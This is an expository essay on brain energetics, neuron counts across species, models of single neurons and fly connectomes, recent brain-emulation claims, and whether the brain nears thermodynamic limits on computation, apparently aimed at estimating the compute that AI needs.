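A mother provides all the energy for her baby's brain while it grows in the womb. The anthropologist Robert Martin proposed in the early 1980s that her metabolism therefore limits how large a newborn's brain can be. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth and colleagues, 2012) applied a similar idea to the length of pregnancy. By the end of pregnancy, a woman uses about 2.1 times the energy her body needs at rest, and people can't sustain much more than 2 to 2.5 times for months. The fetus's needs keep rising, so on this account birth comes when the mother can't supply any more energy.

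The older explanation is that walking upright favours a narrow pelvis, so babies have to be born before their heads get too big. A human newborn's brain is less than 30 percent of its adult size, compared with about 40 percent for a chimpanzee. Dunsworth and colleagues calculated that a human baby born at the chimpanzee's stage would need a birth canal about 3 centimetres wider, and argued that this wouldn't make walking much less efficient. In 2015 Warrener and colleagues found that people with wider hips didn't use more energy when walking or running. Defenders of the older view reply that obstructed labour still kills many mothers and babies, and that a wide pelvis may have other disadvantages, such as giving less support to the organs above it. Biologists haven't settled this, and both limits could apply.

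Most of the brain's growth happens after birth, so the child also needs a lot of energy. Scientific American reports that a newborn's brain uses 65 percent of the body's energy. Kuzawa and colleagues (2014) combined brain scans of people of different ages and found that the brain's share peaks later, at around age five, when it uses the equivalent of 66 percent of the body's resting energy. The body grows most slowly at about the same age, which suggests that children delay growing because their brains need the energy.

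Adults also need enough energy to run their brains. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, that a better diet let human ancestors have smaller guts, which also use a lot of energy, and that this freed energy for larger brains. The human gut is about 60 percent of the size they expected for a primate of our weight. But Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler (2011) compared 100 species of mammals and found that those with larger brains didn't have smaller guts, after adjusting for fat-free body mass. Pontzer and colleagues (2016) found that humans use more energy per day than other apes of the same size, so our ancestors seem to have increased their total energy use as well as dividing it differently.

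The trade-off does appear in some fish. Kotrschal and colleagues (2013) bred guppies for larger or smaller brains. After two generations, the large-brained lines had smaller guts and produced fewer young, but their females were better at learning to use numbers to find food. Such a trade-off could keep a brain smaller than would be best for thinking. Brain size would then reflect how much energy the animal could spare, which may be more or less than a given task requires. A machine's energy is limited too, but the machine doesn't have to divide it between computing, digesting food and producing young.

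### Circuits for hunger and mating

An animal's brain also has to make it eat, mate and look after its young. When Aponte, Atasoy and Sternson (2011) used light to activate a group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, well-fed mice began eating within minutes, without training. Activating only about 800 of these cells was enough. Wei and colleagues (2018) stimulated a neighbouring region and got both male and female mice to mount other mice or retrieve pups.

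Circuits like these may account for much of the variety among the brain's cells. In *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, Siletti and colleagues (2023) measured which genes were active in more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors, and sorted the cells into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. Neurons were especially diverse in evolutionarily old regions such as the midbrain and hindbrain. The cortex, which is involved in much of what people associate with intelligence, had fewer types than its size might suggest.

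The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this supports his division of the brain into two parts. One part, which includes the cortex and cerebellum and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, learns during life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and reactions and steers what the first part learns. Byrnes infers that a learning system can repeat a few kinds of cell, whereas each innate reaction needs its own wiring and therefore its own kinds of cell. If so, much of the brain's genetically specified variety serves an animal's particular needs, and someone building a learning machine wouldn't have to copy it. At least for the variety of cell types, this would support Kokotajlo's guess that most of the brain's complexity is there to set goals.

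The data fit this reading but don't establish it. The hindbrain also controls breathing, balance and the muscles of the face, so not all of its variety relates to drives. In a similar survey of the mouse brain, Yao and colleagues (2023) found that the regions with the most types of neuron tend to have types that closely resemble each other, while the cortex and neighbouring regions have fewer but more distinct types. A count of cell types is also a poor guide to how much each cell computes, because the cortex could have few types of neuron and still depend on intricate processing inside each neuron.

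A designer also couldn't simply delete the second part, because a system that learns needs something to determine what counts as success, though it needn't be hunger. Engineers use a training objective for this. It can be much simpler than a hypothalamus, but a simple objective can also reward the wrong behaviour, as it did when the simulated cheetah learned to slide on its back.

### Large bodies and large brains

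A bigger animal usually has a bigger brain. According to Scientific American, brain mass in mammals rises roughly with the ¾ power of body mass, so a muskrat, which weighs 16 times as much as a mouse, has a brain about 16^¾ = 8 times as large. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, with no obvious gain in intelligence. Some of the extra tissue probably serves the larger body, which has more skin to sense, larger retinas and more muscle fibres to control.

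Biologists have tried to correct for body size with the encephalisation quotient, the ratio of an animal's actual brain mass to the mass predicted for its body size. Humans score 7.5, bottlenose dolphins 5.3 and oxen 0.5. But the quotient doesn't account for differences between species in what a gram of brain contains. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons that lie further apart. Their axons must be longer, and also thicker for signals to arrive on time, which takes more space and energy. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 percent. The theoretical neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues that larger brains have more specialised areas partly because they can't keep all their neurons well connected. Biologists might therefore mistake these divisions, which save wiring, for a sign of intelligence.

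Primates partly avoid this problem because their neurons are only slightly larger in species with bigger brains. Scientific American reports that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke found that the number of neurons in the cortex and their signalling speed, taken together, correlate with intelligence across species better than the encephalisation quotient does.

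Elephants show why it matters where a brain's neurons are. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human number. About 98 percent were in the cerebellum, which may help control the trunk. The elephant's cortex weighed twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, compared with about 16 billion in ours.

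Whales are a harder case for the idea that the number of cortical neurons determines intelligence. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, nearly twice the human count from similar methods. Researchers extrapolating from the whales' hoofed relatives had expected far fewer. If the estimate of 37 billion is right, either pilot whales are more intelligent than anyone has been able to show, or more cortical neurons don't always bring more intelligence.

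### Crows, parrots and honeybees

Birds are a useful test because their brains are small and their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Crows and parrots can solve some problems about as well as monkeys or apes. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz and colleagues, 2016) counted the neurons of 28 species. Parrots and songbirds had on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A blue-and-yellow macaw's brain weighs about 20 grams and has about 1.9 billion neurons in the part of the forebrain that corresponds to the cortex. A rhesus macaque's brain is more than four times as heavy and has about 1.7 billion neurons in its cortex.

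Parrots can match macaques on some tasks, so performing at that level doesn't require a brain as heavy as a macaque's or a six-layered cortex, which birds lack. But the two have similar numbers of neurons, which fits the view that ability depends on how many neurons an animal has for such tasks. Birds are therefore better evidence against a minimum amount of tissue than against a minimum number of neurons.

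Birds' neurons also seem to use less energy than mammals'. Von Eugen and colleagues (2022) gave pigeons a radioactive form of glucose and found from brain scans that each neuron used about a third as much glucose as a typical mammalian neuron. Biologists had thought that a neuron's energy use varied little between species. So even living neurons can run on less energy than is typical in mammals, although the study didn't test crows and doesn't show whether pigeon neurons do as much work as mammalian ones.

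Insects have far fewer neurons. A honeybee has about a million, in a brain weighing about a milligram, and can learn to navigate mazes and landscapes. Giurfa and colleagues (2001), in *The concepts of ‘sameness’ and ‘difference’ in an insect*, trained bees to enter a maze past a coloured sign and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched black-and-white patterns they hadn't trained on, and bees trained to match smells could match colours. They had learned a relation between signs as well as the signs themselves. *Megaphragma*, the tiny wasp whose neurons lose their nuclei, flies and finds hosts with only a few thousand neurons.

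A million neurons are enough for bees to do some kinds of abstract learning. Few people would have guessed this from the brains of mammals, which is a reason to distrust guesses about how many neurons other abilities need. But bees learn only a narrow range of relations, and no animal with a small number of neurons has come close to human language or planning, so we can't conclude that a million neurons would be enough for other tasks.

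### What comparisons between species cannot settle

An animal may fail a test for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. For years elephants did badly on problems that required them to reach food with a stick. Foerder and colleagues (2011) suspected that holding a stick in the trunk interferes with smelling and feeling the food. They gave a young Asian elephant named Kandula a large cube as well as sticks, and he rolled the cube under hanging fruit and stood on it to reach the fruit. Motivation, eyesight and experience with similar objects also affect the results, and no test gives a whale, a crow and a bee an equal chance.

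Related species are also not independent evidence. Suppose researchers compare ten monkey species with ten rodent species and find that the monkeys have more cortical neurons and solve more problems. The monkeys may have inherited both traits from one ancestor, so the twenty species could amount to little more than a single comparison. Statistical methods can correct for shared ancestry, but they can't create more independent cases. This problem is most serious for the abilities people care about most. Humans have more cortical neurons than any other primate, but they also have longer childhoods, language, and many generations of accumulated knowledge to learn from. With only one such species, we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributes.

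## How much of a neuron's detail its computation needs

Comparisons between species count neurons but don't show how much each one computes. If a neuron does little more than add up its inputs, a few lines of arithmetic could replace it. If its chemistry and branching shape are part of the computation, a machine needs either intricate parts or many more simple ones. Some researchers look for the simplest model that gives the same output as a single neuron, and others build whole circuits out of very simple neurons and compare them with real animals.

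### Models of one neuron and what they cost

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a model of how a spike forms in the squid's giant axon. One of its four equations describes the voltage across the membrane, and the other three describe how far the sodium and potassium channels have opened or closed. Modellers still use equations of this kind to study what a particular channel does, because biologists can measure the quantities in them.

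The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is much simpler and keeps only the voltage. Inputs push it up or down, and it leaks back towards a resting value. When it reaches a fixed threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage.

Eugene Izhikevich proposed a model in between, with two variables:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

Here v is the voltage in millivolts, I is the input, and u is a recovery variable that lowers the voltage after activity. When v reaches 30, the model records a spike, resets v to c and adds d to u. Different choices of a, b, c and d make the model fire like different types of neuron.

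*Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) compares such models. It lists 20 features of how real neurons respond to simple pulses of current. Some neurons fire steadily, some in bursts, some only once when the current starts, and some when an inhibitory input ends. The paper then counts the FLOP each model needs to simulate one millisecond.

| Model | FLOP per simulated millisecond | Firing features it can reproduce |
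|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | about 5 | 3 of the 20 |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | several more, but no bursts |
| Izhikevich | 13 | all 20, with suitable settings |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | all 20, with suitable settings |

On these figures, the Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 92 times as much computation as Izhikevich's and reproduces the same features. Each step of the Hodgkin–Huxley model takes 120 FLOP, about nine times as many as a step of Izhikevich's. The rest of the gap arises because Izhikevich used steps of 0.1 milliseconds for the Hodgkin–Huxley model and 1 millisecond for his own. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out how short the steps have to be for an accurate solution and concluded that the two models need about the same amount of computation. They agree with Izhikevich that the leaky integrate-and-fire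 neuron needs the least.

Izhikevich advised modellers to avoid the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron because it lacks even the most basic properties of cortical neurons. But he judged the models by how a single neuron responds to a simple current. A network may not need all of those responses to perform its task, and we can find out only by testing the network.

All four models also treat the neuron as a single point. A cortical neuron receives thousands of inputs along its dendrites, and these inputs can affect one another before they reach the cell body. If that interaction matters, even the single-point Hodgkin–Huxley model leaves out much of what the neuron does.

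### Copying a rat neuron with a deep network

In 2011, Etay Hay and colleagues published a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron from the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch. Pyramidal neurons are the most common type in the cortex. The model divides the neuron's dendrites into many short segments, each with its own ion channels, so a computer must solve thousands of linked equations to run it.

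In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network has to be to produce the same output as the model neuron from the same inputs. They sent random spikes to synapses all over the model's dendrites and recorded the resulting voltage and spikes. Then they trained networks to predict both from the inputs alone, one millisecond at a time.

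The researchers started with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses, and a network with a single hidden unit (a unit between input and output) copied it well. The rat neuron was much harder to copy. None of the ordinary fully connected networks they tried fit it well, but a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters at every moment in time, did. It needed seven layers with 128 channels each. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, describes this as 600 to 900 standard artificial neurons for one biological neuron.

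Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which respond to glutamate but let much current through only if the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds, so inputs that arrive at different times can interact. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units copied it as accurately as the seven-layer network had copied the original. A single hidden unit still wasn't enough, so other mechanisms in the dendrites contribute too.

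They also tested one branch of a mouse neuron's dendrites, with nine synapses and NMDA receptors. A network with only four hidden units reproduced the branch's effect on the cell body. One unit responded most when the synapses became active in order from the tip towards the cell body, so even one branch can distinguish the order in which its inputs arrive.

How accurate the copies are depends on the measure. Beniaguev and colleagues report the probability that the network gives a higher score to a random millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5, and the seven-layer network scored 0.991. But most milliseconds contain no spike, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms relative to the number of real spikes. For the simple integrate-and-fire neuron, they show predictions at a setting that gives false alarms in 0.2 percent of milliseconds, or about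 two per second, which is roughly how often the neuron fires. Many of these false alarms may be real spikes that the network placed a few milliseconds early or late, which may or may not matter to the next neuron.

A brain made of such neurons would also differ from an ordinary deep network in how it learns. Beniaguev and colleagues suggest that only the first layer of each copy, which corresponds to the synapses, would change with experience, while the other layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A computer could then save memory by storing those layers once for all neurons of the same type, but it would still have to run them separately for each neuron.

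### From ten million parameters to eight thousand

The seven-layer network had about ten million parameters. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues suspected that it needed so many because its structure was poorly suited to the task. As a temporal convolutional network, it computes each output from a long stretch of past inputs, whereas a neuron retains information about past inputs in its voltage and in the concentrations of various molecules.

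Their own model, the Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron, has memory units whose values fade at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network updates these units based on their current values and the synaptic inputs. A second version, Branch-ELM, first adds up the inputs on each branch of the dendrites and passes only the totals to the network. They trained both versions on the data from Beniaguev and colleagues and used the same standard for a good enough copy.

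| Network | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, an older type of network with memory | 266,000 |
| ELM | about 50,000 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 |

A Branch-ELM with only 5,329 parameters also met the standard.

Some complexity remained however Spieler and colleagues arranged the model. A good copy of the neuron needed between 10 and 20 memory units, while a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one variable. Accuracy also fell sharply when they removed the hidden layer that combines the inputs. So this neuron, at least in simulation, does more than add up its inputs and compare the total with a threshold. But simple addition worked well within each branch, which suggests that the important interactions are between branches.

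We can roughly compare these figures with Izhikevich's table. If each parameter takes one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, a Branch-ELM with 8,104 parameters needs about 16,000 FLOP per simulated millisecond, more than a thousand times as many as Izhikevich's model. However, Izhikevich's 13 FLOP don't include collecting the inputs. The rat neuron has 1,278 inputs in these data, and multiplying each by a weight and adding it to a total would take about 2,600 FLOP. With those operations included, the more faithful Branch-ELM needs only about six times as many FLOP as the simple neuron. A program that did arithmetic only when a spike arrived would need fewer operations for the simple neuron, which would widen the gap again.

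The Branch-ELM modelled the same target as the first network with less than a thousandth of the parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues had warned that their result was an upper bound on the neuron's complexity, because their training might have missed a much smaller network. Within a few years, ten million parameters proved to be far more than the minimum needed to replace a cortical neuron. The newer figure of 5,329 is also only an upper bound, because nobody has proved what the minimum is.

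Both groups also copied a computer model rather than a living cell. Hay's model doesn't include learning or changes in gene expression, and it leaves out most of the proteins that Thagard counts as processors. Copying everything a living neuron does over days or years could take many more parameters.

There are also reasons to think a machine could manage with fewer. The networks had to match the neuron's response to random inputs, many of which a rat's brain may never produce. The match also had to be accurate to the millisecond, and a circuit may not depend on such exact timing. Spieler and colleagues point out that no neuron has to copy another neuron. A better test would fit a model to recordings from living neurons that are learning something, then check whether a circuit still learns when the model replaces one of them.

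### A fly's brain made of identical simple neurons

Modelling a whole circuit lets researchers check whether errors in the individual neurons affect the result. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled a fruit fly's central brain with 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the type that Izhikevich told modellers to avoid. Every neuron had the same threshold, leakage rate and delay. The neurons differed only in their connections, taken from the fly's wiring diagram, and in whether they excited or inhibited others, which came from software that identifies chemical messengers in microscope images. The researchers adjusted only one number, the strength per synapse.

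They used the model to study feeding. When a fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. In every run of the model, activating the sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the connections at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to switch on 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model had predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, 4 had one. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. Only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would still have been right for 87 percent of types, but it would have missed all 14 that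 had an effect, while the model found 10 of them.

Shiu and colleagues could test 164 predictions, and 91 percent were right, or 84 percent without this screen. Some of the predictions weren't obvious from the wiring diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate that neuron, and recordings from real flies confirmed this. In the model, the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect.

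The model's failures show which details matter. It got some inhibitory neurons wrong because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting a neuron that would normally be active has no effect. It also failed on a neuron called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that can act slowly and at a distance. When they disrupted, only in Usnea, a gene that neurons need to make neuropeptides, the effect on feeding was the same as silencing the neuron.

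These results support Hanson's view that a brain's signals depend on only a small part of its physical detail, at least for reflexes in flies. They don't show that the wiring could also be simpler. The model includes very little detail about each neuron, but it keeps all of the fly's roughly 50 million synapses, and almost everything it does comes from how they connect its neurons. It also doesn't learn, and Shiu and colleagues don't expect its firing rates to be accurate.

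### Filling in missing detail by training

A wiring diagram shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong those synapses are or how quickly each neuron responds. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues estimated the missing values by training a model of the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The model had 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all neurons of one type share the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers. They trained the model to detect motion in video clips, without using any recordings from flies.

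The researchers trained 50 versions of the model and compared the ten best with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Biologists already knew whether each of 32 types of neuron responds more to light getting brighter or dimmer. Together, the ten versions predicted this correctly for all 32 types, and the best single version did so for 30. The model also identified the neurons known to respond to movement in a particular direction.

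The network needed both the correct wiring and the training. It still predicted responses to brightness, but not to direction, when it had the correct wiring and random values for the unknown numbers. Training it with only a rough account of which cell types connect to which led to poor predictions of neural activity.

This second result is about imitating a fly and doesn't mean that detecting motion requires a fly's wiring. Lappalainen and colleagues stress that networks with very different connections can do the same task. A network wired differently from a fly's brain might detect motion well even if its individual units behave nothing like the fly's neurons.

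Simple models of neurons may also work unusually well for flies. Lappalainen and colleagues could treat most cells as single points because many neurons in this part of the fly's brain are so small that their voltage is similar throughout. They had to model one cell, CT1, as many separate units because it spans the whole region and its parts work almost independently. The rat neuron that Beniaguev and colleagues copied also has long dendrites whose parts behave differently. The fly model's success is therefore weak evidence that single points would work for the human cortex, although modellers can often replace one large neuron with several simple units, as Lappalainen and colleagues did for CT1.

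### Signals that a wiring diagram leaves out

The worm *C. elegans* has far fewer neurons than a fly, but its wiring diagram predicts its activity less well. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from what models based on anatomy predicted, and some neurons responded to others with no known synaptic route between them.

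Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also release neuropeptides, which diffuse to other cells. Some of the responses disappeared in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Citing the worm results, Shiu and colleagues warn that their method will fail in circuits that rely heavily on such signals.

The atlas is good evidence that a model with synapses alone is incomplete, but it doesn't show that a model must include every molecule. Another group, Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, mapped which worm neurons make each neuropeptide and which have receptors for it. Their map amounts to a second wiring diagram, which a modeller could add to the synaptic one as slower connections. This would make the model larger without making each neuron much more complicated.

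Such models may also need to include glia. In 2025 several groups reported that astrocytes, star-shaped glia that surround synapses, can change what a circuit does. Lefton and colleagues studied tissue from the mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. They found that noradrenaline, a chemical messenger that the brain releases during arousal, weakens synapses there by causing astrocytes to release a chemical of their own. Biologists had assumed that noradrenaline acts on neurons directly, but the effect remained when the researchers removed the relevant receptors from neurons and vanished when they removed them from astrocytes.

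Alex Chen and colleagues found a similar pathway that affects behaviour. Young zebrafish stop swimming for a while if their efforts don't move them forward. The failed effort triggers noradrenaline, which activates astrocytes, and a chemical from the astrocytes then suppresses swimming. A model that contained only neurons and their synapses would leave out this step between the failed effort and the decision to give up.

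Both experiments show that astrocytes carry signals, which is evidence against the view that glia are only support cells. How much computation this signaling involves is less clear. The effects are slow and reach many synapses at once, so a few extra variables per region might be enough to represent them. Researchers could test this by adding such variables to a model of the zebrafish circuit and checking whether the model predicts when the fish gives up.

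### Brain simulations of 2025 and 2026

Recent publicity about whole-brain simulations often goes beyond what has been measured. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body for the first time. The virtual fly walks, grooms itself and feeds. The brain model comes from research by Shiu, who now works at Eon. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had published the code for this model but had not yet released the link between brain and body, which was the new part.

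Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) explains that every 15 milliseconds, the program turns events in the virtual world into currents in the model's sensory neurons, then reads the activity of a few neurons that normally carry commands out of the brain. Some control turning, one controls forward speed, and another extends the proboscis. The original scan covered only the brain, so Eon couldn't follow the fly's motor pathways through the rest of its body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* reports that the brain's signals instead trigger movement patterns that belong to the body model. The brain model can therefore make the fly turn or speed up, but it doesn't coordinate the six legs.

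Press reports also gave the virtual fly an accuracy that nobody had measured. Cuarto Poder reports that the system reproduced behaviour with 91 percent accuracy, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95 percent for the virtual fly's motor behaviour. The 91 percent figure is the share of the 2024 paper's 164 predictions that agreed with experiments on real flies, not a measure of how closely the virtual fly's behaviour matched a real fly's.

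Realistic movement is weak evidence for a realistic brain. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a virtual animal that Tuthill and his colleagues built as a warning. They connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The virtual animal walked very much like a fly, even though worms have no legs, because the trained network had learned to produce walking from whatever signals it received.

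The same problem affects a series of demonstrations from September 2026. Google and the Janelia Research Campus had released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, with more than 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). Within days, programmers were using it to play video games such as Doom and Beat Saber. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations didn't show a full path from sensing to acting. The Beat Saber player had been trained on one song, made little use of visual input and couldn't play other songs. In several other projects, a flexible trained network added on top of the fly's wiring was responsible for much of the performance. The map is still an advance because it includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked, so future models may be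 able to control a body through the fly's own motor neurons.

For mammals, the main progress has been in scale. In late 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model had about 9 million neurons with realistic electrical properties and 26 billion synapses, and Fugaku took about half a minute to compute one second of activity. This shows that a supercomputer can run a model of that size and detail, but not that the model can see, learn or do anything else a mouse does, because nobody has yet measured the complete wiring of a mouse's cortex. The Decoder reports that Eon hopes to emulate a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years.

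In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. They based the large-scale connections on brain scans, which are far too coarse to show individual synapses. The model reproduced some patterns of blood flow that scanners record in resting people and could respond to images in a visual task. It had nothing close to a person's abilities, so a human number of neurons isn't enough without the right connections between them.

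### Adding a column of numbers

It can cost far more to emulate a brain than to do what the brain does. In Sandberg's example, a person needs about an hour to add up 1,000 numbers. A computer can do it with 999 additions. Now suppose that the computer instead emulates the person. At 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, simulating just one Hodgkin–Huxley neuron for an hour takes

1,200 × 1,000 × 3,600 ≈ 4.3 × 10^9 FLOP

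or about four million times as many operations as the sum itself. With Izhikevich's model the figure is still about 47,000 times as many. The emulation would have to do this for billions of neurons, and at the end it would produce the same total, perhaps with a mistake in it.

The extra computation has two sources. First, the person's method is roundabout. To add two digits, the brain has to recognise shapes, recall facts and keep track of its place, using neurons that evolved for other purposes. Second, each step of that method takes more work to simulate than to carry out, because a computer has to calculate events that happen by themselves in the brain, such as the opening of an ion channel.

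Work on single neurons shows how large the second source can be. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their trained network, despite having millions of parameters, ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it copied, because it reproduced only the neuron's output and skipped the thousands of equations for what happens inside. An engineer who needs only the output of a whole circuit could likewise try replacing the circuit with any network that gives the right output.

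So intelligence may need less computing power than emulating a brain would. Addition is an extreme example, though, because a program that only adds can ignore nearly everything a brain does. A machine can ignore less as it takes on more tasks, and much less if it has to match a person at every cognitive task.

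## Whether the brain is close to the physical limits of computing

If the brain used nearly the least energy physically possible for its computing, no machine could do the same computing on much less than the brain's 20 watts. Physics sets a minimum on the energy that any computer, whether made of cells or transistors, needs to erase information. Most estimates put the brain's energy use far above this minimum, but people disagree about whether it is the right minimum to use.

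### The energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out how much heat a computer has to give off when it erases information. Suppose a memory cell could hold either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the number of possible states of the cell and its surroundings together can't fall, so the surroundings have to make up the difference by taking in heat. The least heat per erased bit is

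k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0 × 10^-21 joules

A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 20 / (3.0 × 10^-21), or about 6.7 × 10^21, bits per second. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, apparently because he took a base-10 logarithm instead of the natural one, so his limit is more than twice too high. With the correct value and his figure of about 8,000 synapses on each of 100 billion neurons, a synapse can erase at most 8.4 million bits per second.

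This ceiling rules out the highest estimates of the brain's computing power. Thagard's protein count, with its arithmetic corrected, gives 10^26 calculations per second. If each calculation erased one bit, the brain would need at least 300,000 watts.

Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving (then Open Philanthropy) uses Landauer's limit to set an upper bound on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. The physicist Jared Kaplan told Open Philanthropy that such bounds are a useful reply to people who think the brain's computing power could be almost anything. But he also compared them to using the world's population to limit the number of fraudulent votes in a US presidential election. Nobody knows how many bits an intelligent system must erase, so nobody can turn Landauer's limit into a lower bound on the energy that intelligence needs.

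### Cannell's case for a nearly optimal brain

Cannell (2022), in *Brain Efficiency*, argues that the minimum energy given by Landauer's formula is too low for any computer that people know how to build. A bit that holds barely more than this minimum is useless, because random thermal motion makes it wrong about half the time. At 0.1 electronvolts, roughly five times the minimum, he expects the bit to be wrong about 1 time in 100. He uses 1 electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, for reliable switching.

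Wiring adds to this, since both brains and chips are mostly wiring. Cannell treats a wire or an axon as a row of segments, each about a nanometre long, that use this energy to pass a bit from one to the next. He calculates from the total length of the brain's fibres and an average of 10 bits per second that the brain needs about 1 watt for reliable signalling, or 0.1 watts if it tolerates more errors.

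Synapses also need energy. Cannell treats each signal at a synapse as an analogue multiplication, in which the size of a current represents a number. Charged particles cross the membrane partly at random, so a current must consist of many of them to be precise. He estimates that matching the precision of an 8-bit number takes about 100,000 particles, which he says is close to the number of ions that actually flow at a typical synapse. For the whole brain, this comes to another 0.1 to 1 watt.

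These minimums add up to between 0.2 and 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain uses about 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a computer of its size, and within a few factors of ten of what a smaller one could achieve.

### What the critics dispute

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil (2023) replied that none of these energy requirements is a thermodynamic minimum. A reliable bit must hold more energy than an unreliable one, but a computer could recover most of that energy when it erased the bit, and only Landauer's small amount would have to become heat. A computer could also multiply digitally instead of using noisy currents. The minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally is about 0.3 electronvolts, compared with the roughly 6,000 that DaemonicSigil attributes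 to Cannell's analogue method. Moving a bit, unlike erasing it, doesn't have to use any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using any.

Cannell answered that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, as brains do. He accepted that he should say so more consistently. He doubts that anyone will soon build a practical reversible computer, which would recover that energy. The physicist David Wolpert is also sceptical, and says in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that most physicists in his field regard the idea as a non-starter. But if Cannell's limit depends on what engineers can build, a new invention could lower it, unlike a limit set by the second law of thermodynamics.

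Even for conventional machines, the limit may be lower than Cannell thinks. In 2023 he helped fund a small prize for technical arguments about his post, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reproduces some of the winning entries. Steven Byrnes rejected the idea that a wire works as a row of segments. When the voltage rises at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, it rises along the whole wire almost simultaneously, so the wire doesn't copy the bit from segment to segment and has nothing to erase.

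Another winner, spxtr, tested Cannell's minimum on 100 metres of ordinary coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal goes in, 0.906 watts turn into heat along the way, and in theory the cable can carry 160 billion bits per second. Its loss per bit for each millimetre is therefore

0.906 / (1.6 × 10^11 × 10^5) ≈ 5.7 × 10^-17 joules

Cannell's lowest figure is 10^-14 joules, about 175 times as much. It isn't a physical minimum, because an ordinary coaxial cable can lose less. But coaxial cable is much too thick to use inside a chip, and spxtr agrees that engineering constraints keep real chip wires at or above Cannell's figure. The contest's organiser, who had earlier given a talk on Cannell's view, said he was now "much more skeptical" of it, though he still thought many of its points about design trade-offs were sensible.

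### Eleven orders of magnitude

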